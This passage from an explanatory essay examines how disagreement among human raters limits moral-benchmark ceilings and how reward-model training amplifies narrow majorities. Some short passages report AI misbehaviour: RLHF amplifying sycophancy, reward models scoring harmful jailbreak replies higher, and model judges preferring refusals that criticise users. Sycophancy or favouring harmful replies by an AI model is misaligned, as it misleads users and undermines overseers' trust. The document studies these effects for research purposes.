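The salesperson and smoker stories, with votes of 7–0 and 7–4, illustrate the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two answers and every split of the population was equally likely beforehand. The 7–0 vote then leaves a 0.4% chance that most of the population disagrees with the majority of raters, and the 7–4 vote leaves a 19% chance. The oracle should therefore match the recorded label 99.6% of the time on stories like the first and 81% of the time on stories like the second.

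Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true ceiling. Its estimate of the best achievable F1 was off by 0.6% when the simulation imitated their stories and by 3.1% when each story had only three raters. The table shows their results on the real test data as F1 averaged over the possible answers.

| | Stories | Paired actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in proportion to the labels | 0.191 | 0.505 |
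| Best language model they tested | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| Human raters | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.707 | 0.846 |

The language models date from around 2019, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between the human score and the ceiling, shown in the last two rows, will stay relevant for longer. On the stories, a model could beat the human score by 0.2 and still be below the ceiling. On the paired actions, the human score is only 0.042 below the ceiling, so a model that overtakes people has little room left to improve. Even an oracle that knows how the whole population divides on each pair would miss roughly 15% of the labels, because each label is the majority vote of five raters, which sometimes differs from the majority view of the population.

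The figure of 0.707 is not a strict maximum. The oracle always gives the most popular answer, but the score weights rare and common answers equally, so a predictor that chose rare answers a little more often might score higher. The method also treats votes as independent, although forum users can read each other's comments. If they follow the crowd, the votes will be more lopsided than their private views, and the ceiling will reflect only how they vote.

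Lourie and colleagues also scored models on how well they predicted the label distribution, using cross-entropy. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each vote, so lower is better. A model that gives all five answers equal probability scores 1.609 on the stories. The best model scored 1.030 and the oracle an estimated 0.742. The oracle can't reach zero because it has no information about who will vote. Unlike F1, cross-entropy rewards a model for spreading probability across answers when raters disagree.

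### Ceilings on correlations

Some datasets ask how wrong an act is on a scale, and researchers then report the correlation between a model's ratings and the average human rating. That average depends partly on who happened to answer. Its reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between the cases, with the rest due to the particular raters. If a model predicted the population's true average perfectly, its correlation with the observed average would be

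highest possible correlation = √reliability.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, calculated such a ceiling using 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel in the streets shown in 494 images. They repeatedly split each image's raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, which gave 0.356. Half the raters give a noisier average than all of them, so the researchers applied the standard correction, 2*r* / (1 + *r*), and obtained a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, about 0.72, although the paper prints 0.737. Their model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.262, a little over a third of either figure.

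The ceiling rises quickly with the number of raters. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that it would be about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with twenty. Two equally good models can therefore have very different correlations because one project hired more raters. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that the ceiling applies only to agreement with the population that supplied the ratings.

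When the ceiling is high, it can show that a shortfall comes from the model rather than from disagreement among raters. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares models with people's emotional reactions to images. The best model reached at least 98% of the stated ceiling for disgust, sadness, joy and pleasantness, but only 56–68% for arousal, meaning how stirring an image is. The stated ceiling is too low because it is the correlation between two halves of the raters, not the square root of that correlation. In one collection the halves correlated at 0.69 on arousal, so the real ceiling was at least 0.83. The correction widens the shortfall on arousal, so the conclusion that label noise doesn't explain it still holds.

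A high ceiling on a correlation does not mean that raters agree, and neither did the Moral Machine's small standard errors. With enough raters, a perfect predictor of the average could approach a correlation of 1 even if people disagreed about every case. A correlation also ignores constant differences, so rating every act two points more harshly than people do would not lower a model's score.

### Why few raters make the ceiling look too high

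The simplest way to estimate a ceiling is to treat the recorded votes as the true label distribution. With three raters per case, this estimate is too high. If the population splits 70–30 on a case, three random raters all agree 37% of the time, and the estimated error of a perfect predictor is then zero. The other 63% of the time, they split two to one, and the estimated error is 1/3. On average, the estimated error is therefore 0.63 × 1/3, or 21%, when it should be 30%. In the worked example with three kinds of case, this method with three raters would give a ceiling of 81.8% instead of 71.7%.

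Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studies how far such errors can mislead. One of his tools is Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that turns uncertainty about the answer into a minimum error rate. The uncertainty is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the answers. With *K* possible answers, any predictor's error rate *e* must satisfy

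*H* ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*K* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a two-way split between *e* and 1 − *e*. With two answers the last term disappears, and the smallest error allowed is the minority's share, which is the exact answer. With more answers, the bound can be much too generous. If a population divides 60–40 between two of five possible answers, Fano's inequality guarantees an error of only about 16%, but the best predictor is wrong 40% of the time. Inoshita therefore uses the exact minimum, 1 minus the most popular answer's share, as his main ceiling. The entropy is still useful for tests that score a predicted label distribution, because a predictor's expected cross-entropy can't fall below it.

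Entropy has the same bias as the simple ceiling, since three matching votes give an entropy of zero even if the population is divided. Inoshita compared several corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the uncorrected votes implied that a perfect predictor would be wrong 25.8% of the time, while an estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1%. The classifier he examined was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it had 13 points of room to improve by the first estimate and none by the second.

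Inoshita then varied the corrections for few raters and for careless labelling together. The estimated share of the classifier's error that no predictor could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, and he treats it as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked, rather than as a sign of superhuman performance. The only claim he considers safe is that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

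These were emotion labels, but many moral datasets also have three to five raters per case. One of his objections applies directly to the Scruples method. A single Dirichlet distribution has trouble describing a collection that contains both nearly unanimous and evenly divided cases, so he uses a mixture of several. Lourie and colleagues simulated a mixture, and their estimate of F1 was off by only 0.8%. However, they report results for a mixture and for three raters per case only separately.

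### Models on the re-annotated ETHICS items

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent comparison of models with moral raters. It uses 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five sections, and leaves out items that common sense or wording could settle. Three people from a pool of five relabelled each item. Three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the new majority labels on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. The raters' raw agreement with each other was 88.1%.

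The models' figure measures agreement with a majority label, while the raters' figure measures agreement with another individual, so their similarity doesn't show that models and people perform equally well. Comparing them requires working out how often a model would match an individual rater. Three people who choose between two answers either all agree or split two to one, so raw agreement of 88.1% means that about 82% of the votes were unanimous. A model that matches 88.9% of the majority labels would match individual raters about 90% of the time if all its misses were on split votes, and about 83% if they were all on unanimous ones. It could therefore match individual raters slightly more often or clearly less often than a typical rater does.

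The distance to the ceiling is just as uncertain, and the models could be at the ceiling or ten points below it. If every item divided the population in the same proportions, about 94 to 6, a perfect predictor would match 98.8% of the three-rater majority labels. If instead people all agreed on about 76% of the items and divided evenly on the rest, it would match only 88.1%. Both cases produce the same share of split votes, so three raters per item can't distinguish them. A fourth rater would help, because two–two votes would be more common if the disagreement were concentrated on fewer items.

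Machidon and colleagues also report kappas of 0.849 to 0.857 for the three models against the majority labels and 0.755 for the raters among themselves. Almost all of this difference, which makes the models look clearly more reliable than people, comes from the correction for chance. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for the raters. If it were 0.51 for both, the models' kappas would be 0.76 to 0.77. Chance agreement may be lower for the models because their kappa pools answers from sections with different labels, so that "morally wrong" and "option A better" count as answers to the same question.

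The models' reasons differed from the raters' even where their labels matched. For the commonsense items, raters and models chose from a list of ten moral principles, such as harm, truthfulness and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.69 between two of the leading models, 0.42 between two raters, and 0.35 between a rater and a model. Raters therefore disagreed a good deal about why an act was wrong, and models differed from raters only somewhat more than raters differed from each other.

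A clearer difference appeared in the section on duties, where the task was to judge excuses. In one item, someone asked about paying cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the raters and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three raters marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the section, the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, while the raters' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38%. A score based on labels doesn't capture this difference. The difference could matter in a new case where an excuse is shameful but still valid.

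This evidence is limited because the five raters share a broadly Central European background and because a model's stated reasons may not have produced its answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Agreement on contested cases

If a test scores predictions against individual verdicts or the votes of a few raters, even a perfect predictor's score will fall as the cases become more contested. In the worked example, its score against a randomly chosen rater falls from 90% to 55%. A drop in a model's score on contested cases is therefore evidence of a fault only if it is larger than the drop in the perfect predictor's score.

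Comparing label distributions avoids most of this problem, because a perfect predictor can report a 55–45 split as accurately as a 90–10 one. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments from the forum that Scruples uses. To reduce the chance that the tested models would repeat memorized replies, the researchers had a language model rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They gave each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

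The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were split almost evenly, it rose to about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 30 for a panel that combined several companies' models. On these almost evenly split dilemmas, the models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

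Averaged over all dilemmas, the gap was about 25 points for OpenAI's models and 22 for the panel. These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Russo and colleagues spread the dilemmas evenly over five bands of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have an expected split of 50–50 on every dilemma and miss the human share by about 25 points on average, ignoring random variation. A predictor that always gave the majority's verdict would also miss by about 25 points, although it would match every majority label. The breakdown by consensus distinguishes these baselines, because the coin would do well on contested dilemmas and badly on clear ones, while the majority predictor would do the reverse. The models resemble a less extreme version of the majority predictor.

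Russo and colleagues reduced the average gap to 8 points by telling the models to consider values that people had mentioned on similar topics. On the most contested dilemmas, they report that the gap fell from 31 points to 5. A 5-point gap is surprisingly small. Unless contested dilemmas attracted more than the average of about 32 judgments, even a perfect predictor would be off by about 7 points on an evenly divided dilemma through chance alone.

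Model judges show a similar pattern on subjects unrelated to morality. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset of everyday conversations composed by professional writers. Five people rated how well a machine-written reply fitted each point in the conversations. The table shows how often a model judge gave the raters' most common score.

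| Agreement among the five raters | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the winning score | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four did | 38% | 80% |
| All five did | 63% | 93% |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. But the bottom row shows that disagreement doesn't explain all of the judge's errors. When all five raters gave the same score, the ceiling must have been close to 100%, yet the judge still missed 37% of the scores on the five-point scale. Agreement with the judge drops when raters disagree even for replies about printers and holiday plans, so a drop on contested moral cases is not in itself evidence of a special weakness in moral reasoning.

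### What a score at the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling limits only how much agreement a test can measure, not what a model or a person can know about ethics. Someone with no moral views could reach the ceiling by studying opinion polls, while someone with better moral judgment than everyone else would fall below it whenever she disagreed with the majority.

The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has about the raters. For example, if the 55–45 cases divide people by religion, a predictor given each rater's religion could match nearly every verdict in those cases. Such a predictor, like Ren and colleagues' model of individual annotators, can exceed the ceiling for predictors given only the text, but the improvement comes from information about the raters rather than about the cases they judge.

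Near the ceiling, a developer can no longer use the labels to tell moral improvement from error. Suppose model A always gives the majority's answer in the worked example and scores 71.7% against randomly chosen raters. Models B and C do the same except on a third of the 55–45 cases, where they give the minority's answer. B chooses those cases because the minority has the better argument, while C chooses them at random. Both score 70.6%. Training either model further to raise its score will move it back to the majority's answer in these cases, even where the minority has the better argument.

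Adding raters would put B further behind A. Against the population's majority verdict, A scores 100% and both B and C score 88.9%, so the penalty for departing from the majority grows from about one point to eleven. Telling B from C would require evidence beyond the votes about which side is right.

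## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Developers train reward models on the same kind of split votes that limit a test score, then use those reward models to train language models. This process can make a narrow majority look almost unanimous. With three or more answers, the one that most raters prefer to each of the others can even lose.

### From votes to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability *P* that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

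*P* = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

Solving for the difference gives

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

which is the log-odds of the choice. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If a share *p* of raters chose *a*, the average loss on that pair is −*p* ln *P* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *P*), and this is smallest when *P* = *p*. A 55–45 vote therefore becomes a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and an 80–20 vote a gap of 1.39.

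Suppose the sister from the earlier example asks a chatbot what to do about her brother's false degree, and raters compare two replies, one advising her to report him and the other to urge him to confess. The vote is 55–45 for reporting. As with the Moral Machine's averages, this could mean that every rater is close to undecided, or that 55% are certain she should report him and 45% are certain she shouldn't. With one vote per rater, both cases produce the same data and the same reward gap of 0.20.

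*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who cast each vote. The Bradley–Terry model fits the first group of raters well because it describes one set of values plus some wavering. When fitted to the second group, the model describes what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical user", a mildly undecided person who may not resemble anyone in the data.

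Developers often lose even the small gap by training on majority labels, which make a 55–45 vote look like 100–0.

### How optimisation enlarges a narrow majority

The next step trains the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

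Take two replies that the starting model gives equally often, with a score gap of *d*, and let *q* be the probability that the trained model gives the higher-scoring one. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

*qd* − β[*q* ln(2*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln(2(1 − *q*))].

The bracket is the divergence from an even split, and it is zero when *q* is one half. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *d* / β.

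The trained model's log-odds are the raters' log-odds divided by β. If raters split 55–45 and β = 0.1, the model's log-odds are 0.2007 / 0.1, or about 2.007, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. The model therefore gives the favoured reply 88% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version, in which the optimal probability of each reply is proportional to its starting probability times *p*^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

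| Raters' split | Score gap | Favoured reply at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 80–20 | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | Nearly 100% |

A penalty weight of 1 would reproduce the raters' split here, but it would also keep the model close to its starting behaviour on everything else that training is meant to change. With no penalty, the model gives only the majority's response, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a 51–49 preference that has this effect.

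The result also depends on the starting model. If it urged confession 90% of the time, the same 55–45 vote with β = 0.1 would raise "report" from 10% to only 45%. Some developers instead leave the model unchanged, have it write several replies and return the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this and penalised training as two ways of shifting a model towards its high-scoring replies. With two equally likely replies and four attempts, the higher-scoring reply is returned unless all four attempts produce the other, so it is returned 94% of the time. That figure is the same whether the raters split 51–49 or 90–10, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

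Enlarging the majority's share is useful when the minority votes are mistakes. If 60% of raters correctly pick the reply with the right date for a battle, the model should not give the wrong date 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues agree that some overweighting of the majority can help with noisy data. But the formula applies the same power whether carelessness or conviction split the vote.

These results describe the best possible solution to the training problem, and real training may stop well short of it. The models Russo and colleagues tested often gave the same verdict nearly every time on forum dilemmas that divided people almost evenly. This is consistent with the results, but a starting model that already leaned one way could produce the same pattern.

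### How often raters split in preference data

HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, contains pairs of chatbot replies that raters compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. According to Slocum and colleagues, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons. If each reply was equally likely to win, raters would agree by chance half the time, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.26.

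Later figures show no sign that agreement rose much. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined votes. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Weighted kappa counts close ratings on a graded scale as partial agreement, so this is only a rough comparison with the earlier 0.26.

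Zhang and colleagues call a pair of replies diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much the annotators disagreed.

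Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
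| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of inability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Slocum and colleagues report almost the opposite view of HH-RLHF, that much of the variation is random. The taxonomy can't settle the question because no annotator was asked twice. A reader can find a sensible reason for most disagreements, but the annotators might still have answered differently a week later. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, their kappa was only about 0.59, so identifying the cause is also partly a matter of opinion.

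Most of the disagreement in the table also has little to do with ethics, such as whether a hot pot recipe needs headings. Disagreements over refusals come closest to being moral, for example when annotators differ over whether a chatbot should explain "acceptable" ways to physically discipline a pet.

### Reward models and model judges on divided pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model should give a smaller score gap to pairs that raters disagree on than to pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using one reward model trained on majority labels and another trained on every annotator's vote. Neither gave noticeably smaller gaps to the pairs that raters disagreed on.

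The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a strongly divided pair gets a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on all votes scored 0.438 and 0.489. Two much larger existing reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. The same models picked the reply that an annotator preferred about two times in three, so they had learned something about what people like but not where people differ.

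The small gap disappears even in models that train on all the votes, possibly because the formula describes a pair whose votes were in the training data, while for a new pair the model has only the text. If longer replies win 67% of the time across the training data, a model may predict about 67% for any pair with one much longer reply, whether or not the annotators of that pair agreed. With β = 0.1 and two equally likely replies, a prediction of 67% becomes 99.9% after training. The 88% figure for a true 55–45 split may therefore understate how much training enlarges the split.

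Model judges, which developers use to compare chatbots, did no better. Zhang and colleagues let a judge declare a tie and counted how often it named a winner.

| How the annotators voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could, to some extent, recognise a tie between two similar replies. It did not treat pairs that raters strongly disagreed about as ties, and if anything it was slightly more decisive about them.

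The judge also consistently favoured compliance over refusal. Where annotators had diverged and one reply complied with a request while the other refused, it chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both replies were refusals, those that criticised the user's request or values won 65% of their comparisons, while those that plainly said the model couldn't comply won 22%. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, one model complied and another refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant reply every time. These judges are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may lean differently. But a developer who uses any such judge on contested cases needs to find out which way it leans, because frequent decisive answers can be mistaken for competence.

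### Three answers and the Borda count

With two answers, a reward model trained on all the votes does at least rank the majority's choice first. That guarantee disappears with three. Suppose the raters now compare three replies to the sister:

- A advises her to report her brother.
- B advises her to urge him to confess.
- C advises her to say nothing.

Sixty percent of the raters rank A over B over C. The other 40% think reporting a brother is the worst thing she could do, and rank B over C over A. A therefore has a 60–40 majority over both B and C.

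Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of its rivals. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C, then A scores (60 + 60) / 2 = 60%, B scores (40 + 100) / 2 = 70%, and C scores (40 + 0) / 2 = 20%. B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A to B.

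The proof starts from the best fit, where the total wins that the scores predict for each answer against all its rivals must equal its actual total. An answer's predicted total rises with its own score, so answers with more total wins must have higher scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any score to any answer, and pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random.

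Solving for the scores in the example gives about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The fitted model is wrong about every single pair:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three votes, and the errors cancel only when each answer's votes are added together. Optimisation then amplifies the differences between the scores, as before. If the starting model gives the three replies equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model advises urging confession about 95% of the time, even though 60% of the raters would prefer it to advise reporting instead.

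B is a defensible winner because it is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40%. If each rater gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last, B has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.2. The extent to which the result depends on C is harder to defend. Without C, A wins 60–40. If the data contained three slightly different replies that all advised silence, B's Borda count would rise to 85% and A's would stay at 60%. No rater's view about A and B changes in any of these cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function as a "hidden ballot box" and lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the known faults that reward training inherits from voting rules.

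Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and costs the others 1 point. Including it would help users by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them would prefer a response without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They add that ignoring intensity can be useful, because a rule that favored whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

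Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment with HH-RLHF shows the effect of hidden context in real data. Some of the dataset's raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the usual practice is to pool the two. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, and the one trained on helpfulness alone did so for 52.4%. The pooled model did so for 25.1%, a result neither group of raters had asked for. As a remedy, the researchers propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one.

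### An incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by voting insincerely under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the same is true of raters in reward training. In the sister's case, raters who want A to win can pretend to prefer saying nothing to urging a confession, while still voting honestly on A. If just over a third of the 60% do this, B's share of the votes against C falls from 100% to less than 80%, its Borda count falls below 60%, and A gets the highest reward.

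A paid annotator who earns a few cents per comparison has little reason to vote insincerely, and would also need to know which replies were close rivals. Volunteers or users with a cause are more likely to have an incentive, because they care what the chatbot tells people, and they can organise. Insincere votes would also be hard to detect, because a rater who prefers silence to confession might well mean it.

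### How far the trained model can fall short

Comparisons can't always identify the answer that is best on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the utility they could have had. The bounds on distortion describe the worst case over all possible populations.

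Their model assumes that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person compares answers by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own. A number *s* sets how decisively people choose. At *s* = 5, somebody who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The bounds also assume unlimited comparisons and treat one prompt at a time. Many of them involve the quantity

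*L* = (*s* / 2) × (1 + exp(−*s*)) / (1 − exp(−*s*)),

which is close to *s*/2 unless *s* is small.

| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on departing from the starting model | With such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least *L* | At least *L* |
| Nash learning | *L* | *L* |
| Reward model training and DPO | More than *L*, approaching at least *s* when *s* is large, and at most *L*² | Can grow exponentially with *s*, or without any bound if the pairs are chosen jointly |

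If each rater makes several comparisons, the first row still holds for every method that does not favour an answer that loses to all the others.

Nash learning looks for a model whose replies would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. It doesn't use scores. In the sister's case it would always give reply A, which beats both other replies. At *s* = 5, *L* is 2.53, so Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the best average utility. Reward training without a limit guarantees 16%.

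An example with two groups of people shows why no method can do better than *L*. About 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With *s* = 5, the minority nearly always votes for its favourite and the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so the favourite wins exactly half of its comparisons. Votes on every other pair also split evenly. The favourite has an average utility of 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, but no method can detect this difference from one vote per person.

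The exponential bound comes from a case where nearly everybody loves answer C, mildly likes A and gets nothing from B, while one person in 5,000 cares only about B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and almost everybody picks C over A and B. Which of A and B scores higher therefore depends on the few votes they win, and at *s* = 10 the minority is enough to put B ahead. If the starting model almost never gives C, and the limit keeps it that way, training can only move the model toward A or B. It moves the model toward B, whose average utility is about 1/500 of A's.

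The example requires C to appear tens of thousands of times as often as A or B in the comparisons but hardly ever in the model's own replies. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on this mismatch, and leave open how bad reward training can get without it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, concentrates on the mismatch and analyses reward training with rewards clipped to limit how extreme a score can be. Its more favourable conclusion, given in the subtitle, is that reward training "is a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second looks more like a refinement of the first than a dispute with it. The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons between replies that the model actually gives.

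Applying any of this to moral verdicts requires an extra assumption. Average utility makes sense for recipes or travel advice, where a reply serves some people better than others. But raters who say that the sister should not report her brother usually aren't saying how much they would gain from that advice. Low distortion would mean that raters get the verdicts they want, weighted by how much they want them. Using it as the goal assumes a utilitarian view of whose wants count before anyone votes.

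### Alignment as a voting problem

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have concluded that training on pooled comparisons is a kind of election and that developers should choose the voting rule deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". It also warns that some proposed replacements exist only in preprints and are not settled practice.

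In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that a model trained on pooled votes affects everyone's welfare exactly as if, for each question, it had picked a rater at random and followed that person's choice. The result relies on the simplifying assumption that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, and it holds only if the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

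They also show that this rule gives raters no reason to lie, provided the raters choose consistently. This is compatible with the Borda result because the two describe different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so each vote makes the answer it favors more likely to be chosen. If a developer instead trains a model to maximize the score, raters again have a reason to rank a rival answer lower than they believe it deserves. Actual training, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, is much closer to the second case.

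Following a random rater yields less total welfare than the best possible model would. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices and used them to calculate the loss.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Individual choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Replies from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
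| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is largest where majorities are narrowest. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which way each consideration should count and differed on how much, while in the Moral Machine they also disagreed on which way. Some of the 41.8% is probably estimation error, though. The model predicts a person's Moral Machine choices only 60% of the time (last column), so its estimate of that person's values is poor, and errors in these estimates would make people look more divided than they are.

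The same framework lets a developer maximise total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Without a floor, some of the 2,387 people who had compared language models' replies ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened whether the rule was to maximise total welfare, pool the votes or follow a random rater. A floor removed those losses but lowered average welfare. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that drop, because protecting them pulled the model away from what nearly everybody else wanted. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floor or the weight of each rater. A developer who pools anonymous votes already weights each rater by the number of comparisons they happened to supply.

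## When pooling raters finds an answer and when it only averages

Developers pool votes partly in the hope that mistakes will cancel out. If raters are all trying to answer the same question and their mistakes are unrelated, the group's answer is usually better than a typical member's. If the raters instead hold different views, pooling only summarizes those views. The vote count can look the same in both cases, so developers need other evidence to tell which case applies to a dataset.

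### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, is that under certain conditions a majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the conditions. The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct however people vote. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is.

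If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum runs over every *k* above *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right.

| Chance that each rater is right | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
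| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

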